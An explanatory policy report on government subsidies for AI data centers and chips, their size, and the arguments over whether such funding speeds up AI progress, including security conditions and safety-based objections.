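# Government subsidies for AI infrastructure and whether they speed up AI progress

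## What governments give to AI infrastructure

Government subsidies for AI infrastructure lower the cost or risk of building data centers, the chips inside them, and the power plants and grid connections that supply them. In the United States, much of the support comes from the states, most of which exempt data center equipment from sales tax. The federal government adds tax deductions, a tax credit for chip factories, and the use of public land. Governments in Europe, Asia, and the Gulf have their own programs. Many of the US state programs are older than the AI boom, and their cost has grown with it. Critics at first objected mainly to the lost revenue. Some now ask whether public money makes AI systems more capable sooner than they would otherwise become, and whether governments should withhold it for that reason.

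### What the money buys

A data center is a building full of servers that run around the clock. In an AI data center, the servers hold AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies use these chips to train models, which means setting a model's internal numbers by processing large amounts of data, and then to run the finished models for customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* (2025), a large data center uses about as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction in mid-2025 was on course to use as much as 3 million households do. The United States accounts for over 45 percent of the world's data center electricity use, which is the main reason most of the evidence in this debate is American.

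Chips are the biggest expense in building an AI data center. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a site drawing one gigawatt costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia for chips and the equipment that links them. Huang has an interest in giving large numbers, but public records also suggest that equipment is the largest expense. Virginia, one of the two largest data center markets in the country, requires operators who use its tax exemption to report their spending. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts their investment in fiscal year 2025 at $48.6 billion. Exempt equipment and software made up $33.2 billion of that, or 68 percent, compared with $10.4 billion for building work and $1.4 billion for buying land and buildings. The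 exempt category also includes chillers and backup generators, and not every data center in Virginia is for AI, so the share for chips alone must be somewhat lower.

Data centers also have to keep buying servers. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which advocates lower taxes, Jared Walczak (2026) estimates that a cutting-edge data center replaces its servers within three years, while Virginia's officials assume five. A rule that makes servers cheaper therefore keeps saving the data center's owner money long after the building is finished.

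### The forms of support

A subsidy is public support that makes a private project cheaper or less risky than it would be under the general rules. The best-known candidate is the state sales tax exemption, which saves a company $60 million on $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6 percent sales tax. Virginia's data center operators reported saving $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, or a little under 6 percent of the exempt equipment's price and 4 percent of their total investment.

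Walczak counts 38 states that exempt new data center equipment from sales tax or have no general sales tax. Nearly all the states with an exemption require companies to qualify for it. Virginia requires at least $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs, with lower thresholds in distressed areas, under an agreement that makes the company repay if it falls short. Texas requires $200 million and 20 jobs, and limits the exemption to single-tenant buildings.

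The cost of these exemptions depends on how much companies buy, since legislatures do not usually set a yearly amount, and budget offices have forecast it badly. In 2023, Texas expected to forgo about $130 million in 2025, but two years later it raised the figure to more than $1 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). Of the 38 states that Bloomberg Tax counted as offering some incentive, 28 considered cutting or ending it in 2026, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Arizona and Ohio have suspended exemptions for new projects. Virginia's legislature adjourned without a budget because its two chambers could not agree about the exemption; it eventually kept the exemption and added a new tax on the electricity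 that data centers use.

Counties and cities can also offer a property tax abatement, which reduces or waives property tax for a number of years. Sales tax is charged once, at purchase, but property tax is charged every year on the building and often on the equipment, so an abatement lowers a data center's running costs. The sums can be large. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers supply almost 45 percent of county revenue from 3 percent of the land. Industry representatives, including an executive of the data center company Equinix who spoke to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, often argue that such revenue makes up for the sales tax that the state gives up. This argument holds only where the locality has not given up the property tax as well. Local agencies in Georgia granted Microsoft tens of millions of dollars in property tax breaks over the years, before the company said in January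 2026 that it would stop seeking them.

The main federal measure is "100 percent bonus depreciation", which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable income in the first year. Before the tax law of July 2025 is applied, a company would normally deduct the cost of a server over several years. The total deduction is the same, but the company gets the tax savings sooner. On $1 billion of servers, the deduction saves $210 million at the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent. If the company would otherwise have spread the deduction evenly over five years, and discounts future money at 8 percent a year, taking it all at once is worth about $29 million more, or 3 percent of the purchase price. The company needs enough taxable profit to use the deduction. The rule covers equipment in every industry, though data centers buy an unusually large amount of it. As of June 2025,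 shortly before the law passed, the Congressional Research Service found no federal tax benefit unique to data centers.

Section 48D of the federal tax code is far more generous. It gives a credit to factories that make semiconductors or the machines for producing them, and the credit reduces the tax bill itself, not taxable income. Congress set it at 25 percent in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the law meant to bring chip production back to the United States. The 2025 tax law raised it to as much as 35 percent for projects that enter service after the end of that year, according to the accounting firm BDO's *Section 48D Credit Opportunities for Semiconductor Manufacturing and Production Equipment Companies*. At 35 percent, the credit on $1 billion of eligible plant is $350 million. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it as a payment. Construction has to begin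 by the end of 2026, but leaders of the Senate Finance Committee want an extension, Leddy reports for the tax news service Checkpoint News. The credit does not cover data centers, though OpenAI asked Congress in 2025 to expand it to include them, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

Governments can also take on risk by guaranteeing loans. The government promises to repay the lenders if the borrower cannot, so the lenders accept a lower interest rate. Cutting the rate on $10 billion of debt by one percentage point saves the borrower $100 million a year, at little visible cost to the public unless the borrower fails. The US Department of Energy already lends to power plants. A July 2025 executive order on data center permits directed the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data center projects, with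 options including loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, notes that Congress could put conditions on such funds when it appropriates them.

Governments can also offer public land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for private AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Cheap land saves developers little because most of their budget goes to chips, as the Virginia figures show. Any large benefit of a federal site probably comes from a shorter wait for permits and a grid connection.

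Finally, a government can buy the chips itself. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot since January 2024 that gives researchers time on public and donated computers. The British government's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. With publicly owned computing, the state bears most or all of the cost instead of a few percent, and decides who may use the machines. The subsidy goes to the users, who pay less than the market price or nothing. The machines are much smaller than the largest private data centers, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

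### Whether an exemption is a subsidy

Tax experts disagree about whether sales tax exemptions for data centers count as subsidies. Good Jobs First, a Washington nonprofit that tracks public incentives for business, says they do. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) treats the exemptions as the main data center subsidy and measures them by the tax revenue states forgo. Tarczynska told Time that they amount to "a billion-dollar subsidy" for an industry that a few big technology companies dominate. Good Jobs First also says that accounting standards require governments to disclose the lost revenue and that at least 14 states do not, Techstrong IT reports.

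Walczak argues from the purpose of a sales tax, which economists broadly agree should fall on final consumption and not on what businesses buy to produce something. If a state taxes servers, the cost passes into the price of cloud computing and then into the costs of the farms, cereal factories and grocery chains that use it. Shoppers end up paying a hidden tax on top of the visible one, or paying tax on food that the state meant to leave untaxed, an effect called "pyramiding". States accept this reasoning for factories. Forty-six of them automatically exempt manufacturing machinery or have no sales tax, whereas only New York and West Virginia automatically exempt the equipment of all data centers. Texas forgoes $11.5 billion a year on manufacturers' purchases, which few people describe as a giveaway.

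On this account, the exemption is called an "incentive" for historical reasons. Older laws defined production machinery with physical goods in mind. When Virginia began losing data centers to North Carolina and other states in the late 2000s, it offered the exemption as part of an incentive package, with investment targets and signed agreements, and other states copied the whole package. The sales tax is also heavy for data centers because they buy so much equipment. Walczak uses a model from earlier work for the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors broad and neutral taxes. In that model, a $1 billion data center with $33 million in yearly profit would owe $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and an average of $9.7 million a year after that, or 29 percent of its profit.

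The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published both views. In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, Adam Michel (2026) sides with Walczak and argues that generally available rules, such as exemptions for business inputs, move the tax code toward neutrality. A month earlier, in *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is*, his colleague Scott Lincicome (2026) named Virginia's exemption as a leading example of subsidies states should abolish, arguing that companies would build the data centers anyway.

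The disagreement is about what to compare data centers with. A data center in Virginia gets no favor compared with a car factory, since it has to sign an agreement for an exemption the factory receives automatically. But a hyperscaler (one of the largest data center owners: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) does get a favor compared with a smaller data center that falls short of the $150 million threshold, or with a Texas operator who rents space to several tenants. Walczak concedes that every state taxes some business purchases, so the pure consumption tax is an ideal that no state has enacted. The comparison with manufacturing is still the stronger one, because a server is a means of production like a lathe. However, it supports an exemption for everyone, and most states have written theirs for large investors.

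The same disagreement applies to the immediate write-off. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* lists it among the federal subsidies to abolish, along with sales tax exemptions and property tax abatements. In *Tax Cuts are Better than Central Planning*, testimony to a congressional committee, Michel (2024) counted full deductions for new investment among the "neutral, pro-growth" parts of the 2017 tax law. York, an economist at the Tax Foundation, likewise prefers an upfront deduction for all investment to a subsidy for a single industry.

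*CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026) calls Section 48D a data center subsidy and argues that letting it expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidizing the AI buildout. Michel excuses sales tax exemptions for business inputs, which data centers use directly, but condemns Section 48D, which pays only chip factories. The difference is that the exemptions are open, at least in principle, to any producer, while Section 48D rewards one industry for making chips, and AI data centers are among the biggest chip buyers. Still, the credit's link to data centers is less direct than the label suggests. It makes AI chips cheaper or more plentiful only if the subsidized factory makes AI chips and its owner passes on some of the saving. Much of the credit also goes to plants that make memory, or chips for cars and phones.

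### How large the sums are

The published figures for state exemptions are hard to compare, because they cover different taxes and different years.

| State and period | Revenue forgone | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, fiscal 2025 | $1.94 billion | State and local sales tax, as operators reported it |
| Texas, 2025 | Over $1 billion | The state's data center exemption |
| Georgia, 2025, study for the state auditor | $474 million | State sales tax only, one exemption |
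| Georgia, fiscal 2025, budget office | Over $1 billion | State and local sales tax, two exemptions |
| Georgia, fiscal 2026, budget office | $2.5 billion (projected) | State and local sales tax, two exemptions |

Georgia shows how far apart two official numbers can be. In May 2025 the governor's budget office expected to forgo $327 million in the coming fiscal year, and eight months later it raised this to $2.5 billion. Around the same time Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study for the state auditor, put the cost for 2025 at only $474 million. (The auditor corrected the study in January 2026, as GPB (2026) reported, because it had overstated jobs and economic benefits. The cost estimate stayed in official use.)

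Much of the gap comes from what each number includes. The study counted only the state revenue lost to the data center exemption. The Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408 (LC 59 0253)* (2026) gives an average local sales tax rate of 3.49 percent, compared with a state rate of 4 percent, and adding the local share would raise the $474 million to nearly $890 million. Georgia also has a separate exemption for large computer purchases, under which 82 percent of the same equipment would qualify. The budget office counts both exemptions and both levels of government, which brings its estimate for fiscal 2025 to more than $1 billion. The rest of the gap, up to $2.5 billion, comes from a forecast that purchases will grow much faster. Justice and Shepherd expected the state's loss to grow by about a third in 2026, so the two offices also disagree about how fast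 purchases will grow.

Even the larger subsidies look small next to what the companies spend. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest between $720 and $740 billion in 2026, though that total has kept changing, and the Tax Foundation cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $581 billion for the same year. The Virginia and Texas figures and Georgia's latest one add up to about $5.4 billion, less than 1 percent of the four companies' plans. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods, the companies' spending is worldwide and not all for AI, and other firms also claim the exemptions. The $5.4 billion also leaves out other states, property tax abatements and all federal support.

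A fairer comparison uses support and spending in the same place. In Virginia, the exemption equaled 4 percent of the investment operators reported for the same year. Under the assumptions above, the write-off would be worth about another 2 percent of a project's total cost. Together, these two measures, which are the easiest to price, probably cut the cost of a typical large American data center by about 6 percent, before any local abatement.

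### Programs outside the United States

Governments elsewhere rely more on direct spending and state ownership. Most of the sums below are announced amounts, and actual spending tends to lag behind them.

The European Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025 to mobilize €200 billion of public and private money for AI. This includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU and its member states also jointly fund a network of smaller public sites, the AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers.

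Britain set aside up to £2 billion in July 2025 for public computing through 2030. It has also designated "AI Growth Zones", where the government offers private developers faster planning decisions and help with grid connections.

China has steered data centers toward its energy-rich western provinces since 2022 under a national plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Cities give companies vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. The state also finances chip makers through a series of investment funds. The latest started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, then about $47 billion.

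Japan's industry ministry pays part of the cost of private AI supercomputers. In April 2024 it approved up to ¥72.5 billion for five companies, most of it for the cloud provider Sakura Internet. Later that year the government promised more than ¥10 trillion of support for AI and semiconductors through fiscal 2030.

India's government pays up to 40 percent of the price of computing time for eligible startups and researchers under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The February 2026 budget added a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from data centers in India.

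In the Gulf, it is often hard to tell a subsidy from an investment. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company that builds data centers and AI models. In Abu Dhabi, the state-linked company G42 is building a data center campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI will be one of its first users. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, is also one of the original funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture in the United States, so some of the public money behind American data centers comes from Abu Dhabi. Whether this money counts as a subsidy depends on whether the funds accept a lower return or more risk than private investors would, which outsiders can rarely check.

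### What "artificially accelerate" means

Opponents of public funding often say that it artificially accelerates AI. Here, that means AI capabilities advance faster than they would have without the measure, where capabilities are what the best models can do, not how many people use them. Progress since last year is not enough to show this, because AI would have improved and companies would have built data centers without any public help. A tax break that only moves a data center from Ohio to Virginia does not speed up AI. If the break lets a company switch on chips that would otherwise have come a year later or never, the company has more computing power in the meantime, but how much that speeds up research is a separate question.

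This definition applies to the sales tax exemption whatever one calls it. Without the exemption, data centers would pay sales tax on their servers. Walczak regards that tax as discrimination and Good Jobs First regards it as revenue owed, but either way it would add the same amount to the price of a chip.

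## The case for public funding, and the conditions attached to it

Supporters of public funding make four main arguments, only one of which always depends on AI becoming more capable sooner. The other three concern where data centers are, how well companies protect and power them, and who gets to use them. Some supporters also want the government to attach conditions to its help, above all better protection against theft.

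### National security

A government has more power over data centers on its own soil than over those abroad. It can inspect them, help guard them, and decide who may use the models inside. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank for innovation policy, made this case in early 2025 at the end of the series *Compute in America*. Tim Fist, who directs its work on emerging technology, adds in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* that hosting data centers lets the United States withhold the best models from adversaries. The government has since begun to use this kind of power. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national control over AI, notes that US export controls now extend to advanced AI models.

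Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compute also makes AI easier to regulate. Training a frontier model (one at or beyond the state of the art) takes enormous buildings, and chips that only a few companies supply. Officials can find and audit these sites, and refuse chips to companies that do not cooperate. Belfield accepts that this argument weakens if developers learn to train models across scattered sites or with far less computing power.

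This justifies a subsidy only if companies are also likely to build abroad without one. The Institute for Progress points to the Gulf states, which offer cheap power and money from sovereign wealth funds. But it lists good reasons for American companies to stay at home, including experienced engineers and the risk that Washington will restrict chip exports to the host country.

Hosting a data center does little good if a rival can copy the AI models stored there. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model for far less than it cost to train. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) indicates that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

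The argument for hosting data centers holds even if subsidies don't speed up AI progress. If a subsidy brings a data center to Texas instead of Abu Dhabi, the United States gains control over it, even if the chips start running on the same day they would have there. Some supporters make a different security argument, that public money keeps the country ahead of its rivals. This argument depends on subsidies speeding up progress and on how the rivals respond.

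### Market failures

A market failure occurs when companies pursuing their own interests supply too little of something the public needs. Supporters of public funding think this happens with protecting AI models from theft. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, the developer loses some business, but the victims of the attacks bear most of the harm. The developer therefore has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. Competition makes this worse, because engineers who work on security are not working on the next model, so a company that takes precautions alone may fall behind.

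Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate how much security private money could buy, using a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. AI companies could reach Level 3, which keeps out moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and Level 4, for highly sophisticated ones, in two to three years. Level 5, meant to stop states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies, because companies cannot run counterintelligence operations or classified sites. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and, as they disclose, could profit from their recommendations.

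One developer's security rules are consistent with this argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a security standard from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It covers criminals, corporate spies, employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods, but not novel attacks by states. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. A company that weighs mainly its own losses would be expected to leave this gap, though the gap may also reflect how hard the strongest protection is to build. Either way, the argument supports public funding for security but not for servers, since companies already buy those in huge quantities.

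Supporters see another market failure in the electricity grid, which no single company can plan. *Compute in America*, a talk by Datta of the Institute for Progress, cites the Cardinal Hickory transmission line as an example. Its public review began in 2014 and it had its first approvals by 2020, but lawsuits delayed completion until 2024. Much of that delay came from the government's own procedures, which Congress could change without spending money.

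The case for public funding is stronger for new kinds of power plant. The first company to build one bears the risk of failure, while later builders learn from its mistakes without paying for them. The Institute for Progress cites a small nuclear plant that the reactor company NuScale planned for a group of Utah utilities. When costs rose, NuScale asked for a price about 50 percent higher and a contract covering 80 percent of the plant's output instead of 26 percent. The utilities refused, and the deal collapsed.

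AI may also benefit people who never pay for it, for example when a published method helps someone else discover a drug. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations had created since 1948. If AI is similar, companies invest less in it than would be best for society. Wider use of existing models could produce many of these benefits, but others may require better models, so this argument for subsidies may depend partly on faster AI progress. The security and grid arguments do not depend on it.

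### Computing for universities and small firms

The largest training runs cost too much for almost everyone. Belfield projected in 2024 that a single run could need five gigawatts of power by 2030, with total investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars, an amount no university or startup could raise. Free models solve only part of the problem because, as a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), points out, a model with an open license can still be unusable for people who lack the computers, data and skills to run it.

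Public programs try to fill the gap. The National Science Foundation's pilot is the first stage of a planned National AI Research Resource. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In Europe, a joint body called EuroHPC buys the public supercomputers and runs the AI Factories.

These programs rest on the premise that outsiders would do useful work that the big companies neglect. A university team might look for hidden flaws in a commercial model, or build one for a language with few speakers. Much of this work needs far fewer chips than a frontier model does. The argument therefore holds even if AI progress doesn't speed up, and a government can support the work by renting time in existing data centers, without adding any chips. The planned gigafactories differ because the EU also wants them to train frontier models.

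The AI Now Institute would prefer to ban data centers on federal land. Failing that, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that Congress allow only those that public research institutions own and run. These data centers would support research that does not depend on ever larger models, use only renewable energy, and report to a federal agency every month. This would serve public access well but give AI companies no new sites of their own on federal land.

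### Faster progress as a benefit

Some supporters want better AI as soon as possible because they expect it to cure diseases and make people richer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. If a new treatment prevents 100,000 deaths a year, getting it three months earlier saves 25,000 people.

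Similar reasoning applies to economic growth. Suppose advanced AI raises growth in a $30 trillion economy from 2 to 4 percent a year. If the faster growth starts one month earlier, the economy will be about 0.17 percent larger from then on, which is worth at least $50 billion a year. A few billion dollars in tax breaks would be a small cost by comparison.

This argument holds only if the subsidy speeds up AI noticeably, the harms don't outweigh the benefits, and a lack of capable AI is what holds the benefits back. In medicine, much of the delay comes from testing drugs on patients. The Institute for Progress notes that new drugs have taken ten years on average from the start of clinical testing to approval, whereas the first COVID vaccine took nine months with the help of a federal program, Operation Warp Speed. That program put public money directly into vaccine trials and factories. A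 government that mainly wants new treatments might gain more by funding a similar program than by making chips cheaper.

### Special Compute Zones

The Institute for Progress proposes that the federal government speed up construction in exchange for better security. The government would designate "Special Compute Zones" where companies could build clusters (groups of linked computers that can train one model) of at least five gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest in early 2025. The zones could include federal land and the sites of retiring coal plants, which already have grid connections.

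Much of the help would come through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Officials could move a zone's orders for gas turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues and lend money for new power plants. They could also shorten or waive the environmental reviews that federal projects normally need, which the institute acknowledges would break with current practice.

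In return, everyone who builds, runs or uses a data center in a zone would have to invest in protection against the most capable attackers. This would include securing their staff, hardware, networks and suppliers, and following existing federal standards, such as those for defense contractors. The institute concedes that these standards would not fully protect against a hostile state, so officials would still have to write some of the most important requirements. The government would provide advice from intelligence agencies, background checks, and teams that attack the data centers to find weaknesses.

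*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed draft requirements for Level 5, written with help from security staff at AI companies. The network that holds the models would have no connection to the outside world. Only approved code could run on machines with access to the weights, and a physical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from copying the weights even if other defenses failed. Each group of these machines would have to stay within a single facility, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. These rules would probably slow a developer's research, so a subsidy that required them might speed up AI less than the same subsidy without them.

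The institute expects companies to accept the deal because they need power quickly. Electricity is a small part of their costs. In the institute's example, an AI chip and its share of the data center cost about $11,250 a year when spread over four years, while the electricity costs about $550. A company that has already bought the chip therefore loses more from one month without power than it would save from a year of free electricity. The deal would also ease the competitive problem, since every company in the zones would bear similar security costs. But a company that built elsewhere would avoid those costs, so the help has to be worth more than them.

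### What became of a similar bargain

President Biden tried a version of this exchange in a January 2025 executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Companies could lease federal land for frontier data centers, but they had to pay full market value and cover the government's costs, so the main benefit was the site itself. They also had to disclose their investors and plan to offer spare computing power to startups.

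President Trump revoked the order six months later. Its replacement, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers more help with fewer conditions. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the administration attributed the revocation to the earlier order's diversity and climate requirements. The revocation also removed the security terms.

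| | Special Compute Zones | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help offered | Land, faster permits, loans, priority for equipment | Leases of federal land | Federal land, faster permits, loans, grants, tax incentives |
| Power supply | Any source | New clean power to match hourly use | No clean power requirement |
| Protection of models | Defense against the most capable attackers | Federal security standards, including for weights | No specific terms |
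| Testing of models | Not part of the deal | Agreement with the federal AI Safety Institute | No terms |

Officials still set conditions for federal land, but the ones they announce mostly concern electricity. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a $100 billion, privately funded campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the developers plan to build more generation and storage than the data center needs. The announcement lists no security requirements for AI models, though the contracts may contain some. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* that the Army is offering land at nine bases to developers who can keep a base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. At Savannah River, one of the Energy Department sites chosen in 2025, the government is negotiating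 a lease with the contractor Amentum that includes two gigawatts of on-site power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). These deals suggest that developers will accept demanding terms in exchange for land, at least when the terms concern power.

### Enforcing the terms after construction

A government has the most bargaining power before it hands over the land or the permit. Afterward it can still cancel a lease or demand its money back, as the Commerce Department can with recipients of CHIPS Act funding. But officials may hesitate to close a site worth $100 billion, especially if their own agencies depend on it. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority, and treating it as one would make a threat to close the site less believable.

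Requirements for how a site is built are easier to enforce than rules for how it operates. Shielded rooms and secure hardware take years to plan, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add them at short notice. An inspector can check for them before the site receives power. Rules about vetting staff or copying models apply for as long as the site operates, so the government would have to keep inspecting.

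Governments would keep some leverage if they paid subsidies in stages. The Institute for Progress suggests releasing federal loans as projects reach milestones, and a security audit could be one of those milestones. States could attach similar conditions to their sales tax exemptions, because data center owners have to buy new servers every few years.

The terms also have to bind the AI company whose models run at the site. At Paducah, that company may be a customer with no lease of its own, because the investment firm Brookfield is the developer and operator. Companies also often train a model in one place and run copies closer to their users, so a thief could steal a copy from a less secure site unless the terms applied to every data center that held the model.

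### Whether companies need the deal

The hyperscalers can pay for their own data centers, and a cheaper loan would hardly change their plans. AI developers are in a weaker position because, as *Sovereign by necessity?* notes, they borrow far more than they earn. Government loans would therefore appeal most to the companies least able to pay for expensive security.

Even companies with plenty of cash can't easily buy permission to build, so federal sites become more valuable to them as more towns refuse data centers. The Trump administration is using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a US survey in which opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months. However, federal sites are not always quick to develop. The Department of Energy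 expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, and a company that can build sooner on private land has little reason to accept strict terms for a federal site.

The greater obstacle is the July 2025 order, which offers companies land, faster permits and financial support without specific terms on model security. Companies have no reason to choose a stricter deal while that offer stands, so the government would have to withdraw it first.

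Congress could instead impose security rules on every frontier developer. The federal government's draft guidance for AI data centers is voluntary for private companies, although agencies may later write it into contracts, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Bills from Senator Mark Warner would place frontier models and their data centers under mandatory federal oversight, and one would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Unlike a voluntary deal, such a law would cover companies that build on private land with their own money. The government might still share the cost of security, since much of the benefit goes to the public, but it could do so without paying for more computing capacity.

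## The case against funding: dangerous capabilities would come sooner

A subsidy may lead to a model being built sooner, even if the government attaches security conditions that can help protect the model from theft. Some critics object because they want more time to prepare for AI that helps people make weapons, puts many workers out of a job at once, or escapes its developers' control.

### The argument in four premises

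1. Subsidies lead companies to run more AI chips than they otherwise would.
2. With more chips, companies reach dangerous capabilities sooner.
3. If those capabilities come sooner, researchers have less time to make AI safe, legislatures have less time to pass laws, and everyone else has less time to adapt.
4. A government should not spend public money to shorten that time.

Whether subsidies add chips, how much faster AI improves with more chips, and how subsidies affect other countries are empirical questions. The effect on other countries matters because subsidies would not bring dangerous capabilities sooner if a rival would reach them on the same date anyway.

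Premise 3 is also partly empirical, because extra time helps only if people use it well. Cheaper chips don't help lawmakers work faster, so a subsidy that brings a dangerous model forward by three months leaves them three fewer months to prepare. But safety researchers also need chips, so a subsidy could leave them less time but let them run more experiments in that time, provided companies share the extra chips with them.

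Premise 4 is a moral claim, and a person could accept the other three and still reject it. A subsidy that brings a dangerous capability forward by three months may also bring a new medicine forward by as much. Supporters who count the lives saved by earlier treatments and opponents who count the months of preparation lost are often describing effects of the same speedup.

### A cost that the price leaves out

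Economists generally argue that a factory will produce more than is best for society if its owners don't pay for the harm its smoke does to others. A subsidy makes it produce even more. Critics can apply the same reasoning to data center subsidies if extra computing power raises the risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt people other than the data centers' owners.

Suppose companies can build five data centers, each costing $10 billion. Each one raises the chance of a $150 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000, an expected harm to the public of $1.5 billion. The government then offers to pay 6 percent of the cost, about the combined value of Virginia's sales tax exemption and the federal write-off.

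| Data center | Worth to its owner | Without a subsidy | With a subsidy | Net effect on society if built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $13.0 billion | Built | Built | Gain of $1.5 billion |
| B | $12.0 billion | Built | Built | Gain of $0.5 billion |
| C | $11.0 billion | Built | Built | Loss of $0.5 billion |
| D | $10.3 billion | Built | Built | Loss of $1.2 billion |
| E | $9.7 billion | Not built | Built | Loss of $1.8 billion |

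Society would do best with only data centers A and B, but companies build four without a subsidy because each is worth more than $10 billion to its owner. The subsidy lowers the price to $9.4 billion, which makes E profitable too. E causes the largest net loss to society because it is worth the least to its owner. Building it turns society's net gain of $0.3 billion into a net loss of $1.5 billion. The subsidy payments don't affect this total, since they only move money from taxpayers to owners.

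The result depends on the $1.5 billion of harm, an invented figure for something nobody has measured. If each data center instead brought $1.5 billion of benefits to outsiders, E would be worth $11.2 billion to society and the subsidy would be a good use of money. Supporters who cite Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create believe the net effect on outsiders is a benefit. Both sides can use the same economics and disagree only about whether the harms to outsiders are larger than the benefits.

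Ending the subsidy would also solve only part of the problem, because the companies would still build C and D. The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm, here $1.5 billion per data center. Anyone convinced by the example has reason to want such a tax, or some other limit, as well as an end to subsidies. But a uniform tax would charge every data center the same amount, even though one that trains frontier models probably adds more risk than one that stores company records.

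### Whether the market's pace is neutral

Governments already speed up AI progress in some ways and slow it in others, although the phrase "artificially accelerate" suggests that AI would otherwise advance at a natural speed. American tariffs on steel and aluminum make data centers more expensive to build. US export rules keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, which slows those companies down but may leave more chips for everyone else. Governments also paid for much of the early research. In 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion, the Canadian institute CIFAR, which receives public money, began funding a program on them led by Geoffrey Hinton. Nearly all of today's leading models are neural networks.

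A supporter could argue that a tax break only offsets another policy. If tariffs add 2 percent to the cost of a data center and a sales tax exemption removes 4 percent, the net saving is only about 2 percent. This answers an objection to favoritism better than an objection to speed, because the tax break still brings the chips online sooner than they would come with the tariff alone. If speeding up AI is harmful, then repealing the tariff would be harmful too.

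The argument from speed therefore works without a neutral baseline if there is reason to think AI is already advancing too fast, and the uncounted harm could be that reason. Some people may also hold a government more responsible for what it pays for than for what it allows. They could oppose a subsidy without supporting a new tax, even if both would change the pace by the same amount.

### Declining to help

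In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace distinguished between refusing to speed AI up and actively slowing it down. Grace wrote that many people worried about AI already agreed with not speeding it up, but tended to dismiss actively slowing it down without much thought. Grace had no firm view on whether anyone should try to slow AI down, but offered "probably" as a first guess.

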